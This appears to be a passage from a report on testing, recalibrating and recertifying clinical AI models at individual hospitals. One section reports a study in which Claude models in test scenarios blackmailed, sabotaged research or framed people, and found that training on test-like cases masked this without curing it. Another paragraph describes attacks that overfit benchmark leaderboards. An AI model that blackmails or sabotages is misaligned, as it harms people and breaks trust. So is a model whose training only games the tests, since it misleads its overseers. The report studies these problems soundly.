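Partial pooling uses the same hierarchical model for groups within one hospital as for combining hospitals, and it moves the estimates for small groups furthest towards the average. Suppose harm rates typically differ between groups by about 0.1 percentage points, and there are three harms among the 500 patients who need an interpreter. Their observed rate is 0.6%, but the pooled estimate is only 0.26%, because the group's own data get a weight of 29%. A group of 50 would get a weight of 4%, so its estimate would be based almost entirely on the hospital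 average. Partial pooling prevents many false alarms and gives better estimates overall, but it hides a small group that really fares much worse. Adu Bonsu suggests it as an interim measure.

None of these methods will give a clear answer for every group, so the report has to include a conclusion about the rest. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who assumes that a model is good enough for a group until the data prove otherwise, with a "pessimist", who assumes the reverse. Suppose the hospital requires the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases in every group, and it catches 4 of 10 in one group. Their formula gives a plausible range of 15% to 65%, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. If it caught 40 of 100, the range would be 32% to 48%, and both would fail it.

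The optimist's rule therefore rewards a hospital for collecting less data. Himmelreich and colleagues did not see this effect when they tried the rule on standard data sets. More data generally improved the score, but they also retrained the models on the added data, which made the models better. A local test leaves the system unchanged, so the bad incentive remains.

Some rules lower the standard for small groups outright. A rule that Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. If the limit is 0.01, a group with 1% of the data and a 70-point gap scores 0.007 and passes. If the hospital collected enough data on that group to raise its share to 20%, the same gap would score 0.14 and fail.

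A third verdict, "not established", avoids these problems because it means that the data support neither conclusion. Published results often lack it. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems in clinical use. For patients in lower-middle-income countries, the systems were right 76.7% of the time and clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.48), and the review describes AI's performance in underrepresented groups as comparable to that of clinicians. But these countries supplied only about 5% of the patient cohorts, and the estimated accuracy was 5.5 points higher for clinicians.

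Scores that account for uncertainty can mislead in the same way. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, measured from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A 12-point gap with an interval from 2 to 22 scores 2, while a 20-point gap with an interval from −5 to 45 scores 0. A group with no gap also scores 0, so reports should print the number of cases and the smallest gap the test could detect beside the score.

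### Should the hospital withhold the model from untested groups?

A hospital could also use the model only for groups for which it has enough evidence. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend this approach for some systems in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*. Their clearest case is a breast cancer model that Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women and offered only to women. Men make up about one in a hundred breast cancer patients, and their disease differs biologically from women's. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that withholding the model from women until it worked for men would have denied many women its benefits without helping any man.

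They find DermAssist, a Google app that assesses skin conditions, a harder case. In the published data for its underlying model, 46 of 16,530 training images and one of 4,146 validation images showed the darkest skin type. Past injustice may partly explain the missing data. One objection to restricting use is that it denies a helpful system to the people researchers have studied least, who often already have worse care. *Generalization*, a paper on AI in patient care, adds that excluding people by social category rather than biology could marginalise them again.

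Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that disadvantaged groups deserve priority, but not so much that everyone else should lose a large benefit. They would require openness about the exclusion, better access to human diagnosis for those excluded, and urgent data collection. They concede that very small groups may never be included, and that companies may put less effort into including minority groups if they can sell a version for the majority first. They therefore want regulators to enforce the plan for including minority groups.

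Their argument is strongest when the system would do the excluded group more harm than good. If DermAssist gave dark-skinned users more false alarms but still led more of them to effective treatment, they would offer it to everyone and provide accurate figures for each group. A verdict of "not established" doesn't show whether a hospital's system would do the group more harm than good. The answer also depends on the care patients would get without the system. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, raises the problem of declining human expertise. If clinicians lose skill as they come to rely on algorithms, exclusion could leave patients worse off than before the system arrived.

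If the hospital applied the restriction to every combination of characteristics, it would also have to withhold the model from everyone. Each patient belongs to one of the hospital's 80 groups, and a year's 125 admissions from one group are too few to show that its harm rate is below 1 in 500. The restriction can work only for a few groups that the hospital has a specific reason to worry about. The hospital could keep calculating scores for those patients without showing staff the scores, so evidence would build up without changing the patients' care.

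## How does testing on local data differ from training on it?

A hospital whose local test goes badly can also change the model. It might move the alert threshold, or the vendor might adjust or retrain the model on the hospital's records. Such local adaptation often improves a model, but it also changes the system that was tested, so the old result describes a version the hospital no longer uses. The new version needs its own test, as it would after a vendor update, on cases that weren't used to adapt it.

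Local cases used to train or adjust a model can't also be used to test it, just as developers can't test a model on the patients they built it on. The score would be biased, meaning too high on average if the hospital repeated the whole process many times.

### From a new threshold to a new model

Possible changes to a model range from adjusting one number to building a new one. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they require more data, and less of the old test result still applies afterward.

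| Local change | What it alters | Local data needed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None, apart from the test | Nothing |
| New threshold | Who gets an alert | Dozens to hundreds of patients with the condition | Missed cases, false alarms and harm rate |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks, but not their order | Hundreds to many thousands of patients | Predicted risks, and alerts unless the threshold moves too |
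| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's internal weights | Usually more than recalibration | Everything |
| Training afresh | The whole model | Usually the most | Everything |

Moving the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC. The hospital sets the new threshold using patients known to have had the condition, and if there are few such patients, the threshold will often miss its target. If the hospital picks the threshold that catches 85% of 30 sepsis cases, the share of later cases caught will have a standard deviation of 6 or 7 percentage points. With 439 cases, the standard deviation is under 2 points.

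Measuring accuracy on the same patients used to choose the cutoff adds a bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examined 100 studies with 44,503 participants and found that choosing the cutoff that performed best in a sample exaggerated the questionnaire's sensitivity in that sample, though less so in larger samples. The paper cites a review in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. In that review, 76% of studies chose a cutoff other than the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using it in their own population.

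Recalibration usually means estimating two numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, and converting each old risk *p* into a new risk *p*′:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The intercept raises or lowers every predicted risk. With the slope left at 1, an intercept of about −1.05 turns a predicted risk of 7.6% into 2.8%, roughly the correction EuroSCORE needed by 2011. The slope corrects how widely the predicted risks are spread. With the intercept at 0, a slope of 0.8 turns a predicted risk of 90% into 85%, and 10% into 15%.

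Recalibrating a model requires estimating only two numbers, which takes less data than refitting the whole model. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibrating, and often needed much more data to do as well.

A model recalibrated on local data needs a new test. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* applied a model of depressive symptoms, built on data from British volunteers, to 135 sleep apnoea patients at a Chinese hospital. The predicted risks were far too low. The researchers then recalibrated the model on those 135 patients. When they checked it on the same patients, the calibration intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, which are the ideal values. The method automatically produces those values on the data it was fitted to, so they don't show how well the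 model would work for other patients. The paper says that the update is not independent validation.

The researchers also left the threshold at 11.7%, although nearly every predicted risk was now above it. Specificity fell from 50% to 2%, or one patient in 46, while the AUROC stayed at 0.81. If they had applied the same formula to the threshold, the model would have flagged the same patients as before. A hospital that adjusts its threshold this way can keep its earlier figures for missed cases and false alarms.

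Fine-tuning continues the model's training on local cases, so it can change how the model ranks patients. Adding a new predictor can do the same, and *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* likens this to developing a new model, which would need another external validation. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older rule that researchers should measure how the existing model performs in the new data before making any change. They need that measurement to tell whether the change helped.

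### When the same cases do both jobs

Suppose a vendor offers 20 variants of the sepsis model, each of which catches 80% of sepsis cases. The hospital tests them all on the same 100 patients with sepsis and keeps the one that catches the most. Each variant's result has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so some variants look better than they are. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest result will average about 87%, but the chosen variant will catch only 80% of new cases.

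More cases reduce this bias. With 1,000 sepsis patients, the winning variant would appear to catch about 82% of them. The bias is also smaller when the variants tend to miss the same patients, as versions of one model usually do. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the winner on 100 cases would appear to catch about 84%. The hospital can still try 20 variants, and if some really are better, it will probably pick one of those, but it can't quote the winning score as the model's sensitivity.

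Once a model has been repaired to handle particular cases, a clean rerun of those cases is no evidence about new patients. Suppose the hospital reviews 3,000 admissions and finds six harms. The vendor changes the model until it handles all six correctly, reruns the 3,000 admissions and reports no harms. By the rule of three, that would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 0.1%. But a patch that recognised only those six patients would produce the same clean rerun and leave the true harm rate at 0.2%. Testing on 3,000 new admissions would probably expose the problem, because a model with a harm rate of 0.2% would cause no harms in them only about one time in 400. The old cases are still worth rerunning, because they can show that the repair failed or broke something else.

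Cases used for tuning can't also be held back for testing, and a smaller test gives a weaker bound. If the hospital tests on all 4,000 labelled admissions, the best 95% bound it could reach is 0.075%. If it uses 1,000 of them for tuning, the best bound rises to 0.1%.

Whether using local cases for tuning weakens the test depends on the harm limit the hospital needs to certify. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it effectively doesn't, because 2,995 harm-free admissions are enough to pass and a test that allows one harm would take 4,742, more than the hospital has. An untuned model with a true harm rate of 1 in 4,000 has a 47% chance of passing, which rises to 69% if tuning halves that rate. But for a stricter limit of 0.08%, the hospital would need about 3,750 harm-free admissions, so using 1,000 for tuning would leave too few to certify the model, however good it became.

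### Leakage

Held-back cases provide a fair test only if they are really separate from the cases used for tuning. Researchers use the term "leakage" when information about the test cases gets into the tuning data.

One source of leakage is a patient who appears in both the tuning and test sets. If researchers split hospital stays at random into two halves, a patient with two stays has an even chance of appearing in both. A model tuned on one half could then score well on the other by relying on that patient's unusual blood counts instead of signs of sepsis. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's stays in the same half.

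Tuning and testing a model on data from the same period causes a similar problem. If a hospital randomly splits one winter's admissions, both halves will include patients from the same flu outbreak and readings from the same faulty thermometer, so the test can't show how the tuned model will do once the outbreak ends and the thermometer is replaced. Tuning on earlier months and testing on later ones is closer to how the hospital will use the model.

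For language models, the usual problem is paraphrased test items in the tuning set. If developers write ten versions of each harmful request and split the prompts at random, almost every request in the test set will also appear, reworded, in the tuning set. They should instead keep all versions of a request in the same set. Even a careful split can depend on trusting developers. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing language models and machine translation in two Namibian languages, sets aside 180 of its 600 items for the headline score. All 600 will be public, and developers will promise not to look at the 180 while they build their systems.

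### Using one test set many times

A held-out set can also lose its independence gradually. Each time developers use its score to decide what to change, the next version depends a little on the test cases, even if nobody trains on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that using held-out data to choose characteristics can inflate a classifier's score on that data, even when there is nothing to learn. The researchers generated 20,000 cases with random labels and 10,000 random characteristics each, then trained on half the cases and held out the rest. They kept characteristics that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data, but this one scored over 63% on both halves. The researchers had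 used the held-out half only to check one characteristic at a time, which looks like good practice.

An algorithm called Thresholdout makes held-out data reusable by answering questions about it, so developers never see it directly. The algorithm compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training score, and the developers learn only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It stops answering when it reaches the limit. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the held-out half.

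The proof covers a huge number of questions as long as few of them reduce the budget. But to guarantee answers to 100 questions within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires about 5.5 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. With those settings, the reported accuracy could still be off by 4 points, which is too imprecise to measure a harm rate near 1 in 1,000.

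For rare harms, it is more practical for the hospital to tell the vendor only whether each version passed. Suppose the vendor may submit up to five versions for testing on the same admissions and stops at the first pass. Before each new submission, the vendor knows only that the earlier versions failed, so the new version can't depend on which patients came to harm. If the hospital tests each version at the 1% level, the chance that it passes any unsafe version is at most 5%. A version needs 4,603 harm-free admissions to pass, and the hospital can test all five versions on the same 4,603. Using new admissions each time could take 14,975.

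If the vendor can keep submitting after a pass, each sequence of passes and failures may lead to a different next version. Over five rounds there are 31 possible tests, and dividing the 5% among them raises the requirement to 6,427 admissions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats repeated changes to medical algorithms as this kind of tree. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses similar accounting for AI agents that improve themselves against a fixed benchmark. The calculation no longer holds if the hospital tells the vendor which patients the model harmed.

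Detailed feedback makes overfitting easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the leaderboard's feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard also showed task-by-task results for entries that no earlier entry had dominated, the share rose to 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

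Ordinary tuning seems to do much less damage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing the best of 30 settings on the test set with choosing it on separate data, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language tasks. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and task, and the top-ranked model stayed the same on every task.

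This is reassuring for someone who only wants to pick the best model. But a certificate depends on the score itself, and an error of 0.1 percentage points is as large as a harm limit of 1 in 1,000. Fregonara and colleagues also chose their settings at random, and they acknowledge that someone who uses each result to choose the next settings could overfit more.

### Adapting a COVID-19 model at four NHS trusts

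Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, made an early comparison of several kinds of adaptation. They trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of emergency patients at four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. They then tested each trust's model at the other three unchanged, with a new threshold, and after fine-tuning. They aimed to detect 85% of COVID-19 cases. The results below are averages for the three models trained at the other trusts.

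| Trust | COVID-19 cases used to set the threshold | COVID-19 cases in the test | Sensitivity as is | With new threshold | Fine-tuned | AUROC as is or with new threshold | AUROC fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 145 | 2,012 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 439 | 384 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 93 | 91 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
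| Bedfordshire | 30 | 29 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

At the three larger trusts, the new threshold accounted for most or all of the gain in sensitivity. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning worked best. It did produce the best AUROC, but the two methods were too close on sensitivity to tell which was better. Fine-tuning used only half of each trust's training data, but at the three larger trusts its AUROC came within about 0.02 of a model trained entirely on local patients.

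The researchers chose each new threshold to catch 85% of the positive cases in the tuning data. At Oxford and Portsmouth, the thresholds caught only about 80% of those in the separate test data, so a trust that quoted the tuning figure would have overstated its model's sensitivity. Oxford's tuning data came from the first wave of the pandemic and its test data from the second, so changes over time may explain part of the shortfall there.

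The Bedfordshire test was too small to show whether adaptation helped. A sensitivity of 86.2% means that a model detected 25 of the 29 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for that single model's sensitivity is about 68% to 96%.

Yang and colleagues also prevented a less obvious kind of leakage. Before a model can use patient records, someone has to fill in missing values and put the measurements on a common scale. An earlier study of the same trusts had done this at every site with figures from the training data. Yang and colleagues processed each test set using its own averages, so this step passed no information between hospitals. A working hospital would have to use the averages of earlier local patients, because it doesn't know those of patients who haven't arrived yet.

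### Hospitals with too few patients to recalibrate

In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) asked whether small hospitals have enough patients even for the two-number recalibration. They studied a score that predicts unplanned readmission or death within 30 days, at an urban medical centre in Tennessee and two partner hospitals in mostly rural areas. They used Riley and colleagues' sample-size method to calculate how many patients each site would need.

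| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available per year |
|---|---|---|
| Urban medical centre | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| Larger rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

The larger rural hospital would need about five years to collect enough patients, and the smaller one about 17. Estimating two numbers requires such large samples probably partly because the score performed poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.68, and a slope is hard to estimate when predictions barely separate the patients.

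Brown and colleagues kept recalibration and testing separate by recalibrating on one year's patients and testing on the next year's. Recalibrating on only local data brought the rural hospitals' calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more than with the urban centre's formula. Pooling data from all three hospitals made little difference, because the urban centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients. The researchers also resampled each rural hospital's records until there were nominally enough. This worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one, where they suspect overfitting.

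They then ran simulations on intensive-care records from hospitals across the United States, grouped by region and size, and measured how far the calibration intercept and slope were from their ideal values. For one group of smaller hospitals in the Northeast, local recalibration cut that distance from 0.90 to 0.21. For the smallest hospitals in the South, it raised the distance from 0.20 to 0.77, even with 3,242 patients, more than half of the 5,787 required. Recalibrating on too few patients can therefore be considerably worse than keeping the formula from a larger hospital.

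Brown and colleagues suggest making up the shortfall with synthetic patients, which a neural network generates from real records. For those smallest Southern hospitals, the best synthetic data reduced the distance to 0.39, which was better than local data alone but still worse than using the larger hospital's formula unchanged. Synthetic data did better in some of the other simulations. But neither resampling nor generation adds real local patients, and a test on synthetic patients would partly measure how well the generator imitates real ones. Brown and colleagues point out that the same sample-size guideline applies to validation. The smaller rural hospital therefore has too few patients for either training or validation, even before it divides them between the two.

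### Should a hospital recalibrate before it knows the cause?

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to adjusting a model as soon as its predictions are off, without asking why. In its hypothetical example, hospital A builds a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the predicted risks inaccurate and recalibrates the model, but the predictions are off because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. If hospital B's method is the unusual one, most other hospitals should still use the original model. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at hospital B.

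A model that predicts delirium in intensive care overestimated the risk in other countries, possibly because sedation and admission policies differ. A prostate cancer model was built on data from a trial that recorded every patient's family history. Clinicians tend to note only the remarkable cases, so a family history in routine records means a higher risk than one recorded in the trial. Any hospital that relies on routine records can use that finding. Swaminathan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to run a separate validation study at each of the roughly 5,000 US hospitals with intensive care, since many of these units have fewer than five beds.

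In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) propose that hospitals and manufacturers repeat local validation at intervals and fine-tune the model whenever its performance falls below a set level, without first finding out why. They argue that developers can't foresee every cause of failure, so the procedure should work whatever the cause is. They use the first Epic sepsis model as their example and say that letting hospitals set its threshold was not enough to fit it to local patients. Hospitals could stop using a poor model, but only the manufacturer has the technical access to fine-tune it.

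Other papers also favour routine adaptation. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk* says that local recalibration "should be the rule, not the exception". *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies* found that regular updating improved overall performance with every strategy tested.

Recalibration can hide a fault, which is the strongest reason to look for a cause first. Suppose half of a hospital's thermometers send Fahrenheit readings to a model designed for Celsius. Recalibration could correct the average predicted risk but leave individual patients' predicted risks badly wrong, and staff would then have less reason to check the thermometers. If the mix of patients has gradually changed instead, there may be nothing to repair, and recalibration is a sensible response.

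Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the cause. But they go too far in suggesting that knowledge of causes can be applied in new settings without collecting more data. A hospital that knows its sedation practice is unusual may be able to guess which direction the predictions will err in, but it still needs data from its own patients to find out by how much.

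### Training a language model on cases like the test

Developers of language models face a similar choice when a safety test finds a failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct such a failure in its Claude models. Three tests placed a model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

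The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

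Another set of training data, quite unlike the tests, consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on the conversations also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

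The test-like scenarios could cause this problem without including any of the actual test cases. The 1% may well be accurate for new scenarios of the same kind, but it is poor evidence about behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

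The audit also covers a limited set of situations, and developers who repeatedly use it to choose training methods will gradually fit their models to it too. A good test score is better evidence of general improvement when the training data looked nothing like the test, and the same would hold for safety training in a local language.

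## How long does a local result hold, and who has to renew it?

A certificate for January to June is still true in July, but it covers only those six months. To rely on it in July, the hospital has to assume that the harm rate hasn't risen since. This assumption can fail if patients or medical practice change, the supplier updates the model, staff start using it differently, or the model itself changes the outcomes its testers count.

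Patients and practice usually change slowly. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery risk model, predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred in 2001 and 2.7 times as many in 2011. If the error grew steadily, it grew by about 7% a year. A hospital that had corrected the model and could tolerate a new error of 20% would have had to check it again after about two and a half years.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around the time of surgery. Only nine had tested a model at another institution. Ten studies predicted such complications as a group, and seven of them reported an AUROC above 0.8. Two of the ten also tested their model on later patients at the same institution, and performance fell substantially in both. Two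 studies are too few to show how fast such models usually decline, but they suggest that the original results did not reliably predict performance even on later patients at the same hospital.

In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) list scanner upgrades and new imaging protocols among the events that should prompt a radiology department to retest its AI.

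A supplier update ends a certificate outright, because the certificate is issued for a specific version. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 16 weeks at a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year. If the supplier releases a new version every 13 weeks, the hospital will never finish testing one before the next arrives.

The hospital can save time by running the old and new versions on the same stored records. Suppose it has certified that the old version's harm rate is at most 0.10%, and in 10,000 stored admissions the new version never drops or delays an alert the old one gave. By the rule of three, the share of admissions that lose an alert or get it later is at most 0.03%. The new version's harm rate is therefore at most 0.13%, with at least 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong. This assumes that new patients resemble the stored ones and that staff respond to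 the new version as they did to the old. Staff may respond differently if the new version raises many more false alarms.

A gradual rise in a rare harm is hard to detect. Even a doubling would probably not show up when comparing one year's admissions with the next. Changes in more common events can be detected sooner. If the share of patients who trigger an alert rises from 15% to 18%, two months of data are enough to detect it about nine times in ten. Such a rise is a reason to investigate, but a steady share doesn't prove that the right patients are getting alerts.

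### When a useful alert looks like a mistake

A model that works can appear to get worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis under the hospital's usual care. The model flags 300 of them, along with 1,200 patients who would not develop it. While the alerts are hidden, the records reflect these numbers correctly. The hospital then switches the alerts on, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 300.

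| | Alerts hidden | Alerts switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis on record | 300 | 150 |
| Other patients with sepsis on record | 200 | 200 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Alerts that appear correct | 20% | 10% |

The model hasn't changed, and its alerts led to treatment that prevented sepsis in 150 people. But those 150 cases now count as false alarms, because the records show an alert and no sepsis. If treatment had worked for all 300 people, every alert would have looked like a false alarm.

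Acting on these figures could harm patients. Patients whom the model puts at 20% risk now develop sepsis only 10% of the time, so an analyst might recalibrate the model to lower their predicted risk to 10%. If the alert threshold were 15%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts. Staff would stop treating them early, and the 150 cases of sepsis would return. Automatic retraining on the hospital's recent records could cause the same harm without anyone noticing.

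Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If staff respond to an alert by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics, and the hospital identifies sepsis partly from those orders, some alerts will be counted as correct only because they prompted the orders. The two errors push measured accuracy in opposite directions, and accuracy figures from after the launch don't show which is larger.

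A certificate based on harms per admission avoids the first error. The patients who may come to harm are the 200 with sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged, and that number is the same in both columns of the table. Sensitivity falls only because there are fewer cases of sepsis in total.

To measure accuracy properly after the launch, the hospital could keep hiding the alerts for a random tenth of its patients. That would give about 50 cases of sepsis a year unaffected by the alerts, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 14 percentage points. But about 15 cases of sepsis a year would occur that an alert could have prevented. Once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts help, that is a lot of harm to accept for a rough estimate.

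### What a silent trial can and cannot show

A silent trial runs the model on current patients without showing its output to the people treating them, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. It shows whether the data feed works, how many alerts staff would receive, and whether the alerts would come before doctors began treatment. The scores can't prevent the outcomes they predict, because they don't influence care.

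That advantage disappears if another alert is running at the same time. Suppose a hospital tests the second version of a sepsis model silently while staff still respond to the first. When both versions flag the same patient and treatment prevents sepsis, the new version's alert is counted as a false alarm. The new version will therefore look worse the more cases the old one helps prevent.

A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and their response can decide whether the hospital meets its limit. Suppose that, without the model's help, doctors treat 190 of the 200 unflagged sepsis patients in time. The other ten come to harm, which is 0.1% of admissions, with an upper confidence bound of 0.17%. The hospital could issue its certificate for a limit of 1 in 500 (0.2%). If doctors then come to rely on the alerts and treat only 170 of the 200 in time, 30 patients come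 to harm, or 0.3% of admissions. That is over the limit, although the model and the patients haven't changed.

A certificate based on a silent trial covers the model's performance only while staff aren't using it, so the first renewal should come soon after launch, however good the silent results were.

### Should recurring local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose making such tests routine. Studies of whether a model helps patients are supposed to follow external validation, but researchers rarely carry them out, so external validation has become the final test in practice. Youssef and colleagues think it is inadequate for that role. Researchers often choose external data because they are available, not because they represent the patients on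 whom hospitals will use the model. Youssef and colleagues would also be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

Under this proposal, each hospital tests the model before deploying it and repeats the test at intervals. The hospital starts with historical records if it has them, then runs a silent trial and fine-tunes the model on the data from that trial. The idea comes from MLOps, the engineering practice of monitoring and updating machine-learning models in use.

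The case for testing each site is strong, but the proposal leaves out three numbers that a safety test needs: a minimum number of cases, an interval between tests and a level of performance at which a hospital must stop using the model. Small amounts of local data may help to adapt a model, as Youssef and colleagues say, but they can't rule out a rare harm. Fine-tuning after the silent trial also leaves the hospital with a version that the trial didn't test.

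Small hospitals may lack the patients and staff to repeat local validation. For radiology AI, Awais and Rehman suggest a basic team of a radiologist, an IT or informatics specialist, a medical physicist, a safety lead and a contact at the vendor. They also describe minimum checks that a department without data scientists could manage. The department would assemble a representative set of local cases and compare the AI's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard. After launch, it would track the number of alerts, how often radiologists overrule them, and cases where the AI and radiologists disagree. These checks would catch large failures with few resources, but they would not catch findings that both the AI and the radiologist miss, because those produce no disagreement.

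Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital checks a model every quarter and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 46%. A hospital with 20 models should expect about four false alarms a year. Sequential methods can control this error, but they respond more slowly to small changes.

Renewing a certificate is harder still. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 4,000 passes the shortest test for a limit of 1 in 1,000 only 47% of the time. If the hospital runs that test three times in a year, this acceptable model will pass all three only 11% of the time. A longer test, using about 9,150 admissions (11 months of data), could allow up to four harms, and the same model would pass 92% of the time. But this test would be slower to reveal a change. If the harm rate rose to 1 in 500 in the last of the 11 months,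 the model would still pass about two times in three, even though current patients faced twice the permitted rate.

Repeated testing makes validation data less reliable only when a hospital reuses the same old cases to approve every update. It can avoid this by using new patients for each test.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that a bad model should never reach a hundred hospitals in the first place.

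If 100 hospitals each tested a model whose harm rate was exactly at the limit, about five would pass it by chance, and together they would review nearly 300,000 admissions. A few varied sites could reject a much worse model with a small fraction of that work. Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model, for example, mattered most to the hundreds of other hospitals already using the model.

Youssef and colleagues could reply that they object to the belief that a model is safe everywhere once it passes an external test. That is a reason to add local tests, but not to drop external ones. Poor results at several different hospitals are a good reason to reject a model or demand an explanation, and even a model with good results still needs a local test. Hospitals would also need to publish their local results so that others don't have to discover the same fault for themselves.

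### What hospitals do

American hospitals test their models more than they used to. In 2023, 61% of the 1,696 hospitals that used predictive models checked them for accuracy and 44% checked them for bias, according to MedTech Dive. These percentages are easy to misread as shares of all 2,425 hospitals in the national survey.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), from the US health IT office, reports that 82% of hospitals had tested models for accuracy in 2024 and 74% had tested for bias. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated, from "none" to "all", and these figures include hospitals that had tested only a few. The 2023 figures almost certainly count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, so the difference between 61% and 82% for accuracy does not show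 a one-year jump in testing. On the stricter measure, the share of hospitals rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that had tested any models hardly changed, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias.

| Hospitals using predictive models | Most or all tested for accuracy, 2023 | 2024 | Most or all tested for bias, 2023 | 2024 | Most or all monitored after launch, 2024 |
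|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% | 47% |

Independent hospitals lag furthest in accuracy testing. In one year, the gap between them and hospitals in larger systems grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. Government-owned hospitals and those that don't use the leading records vendor also test less.

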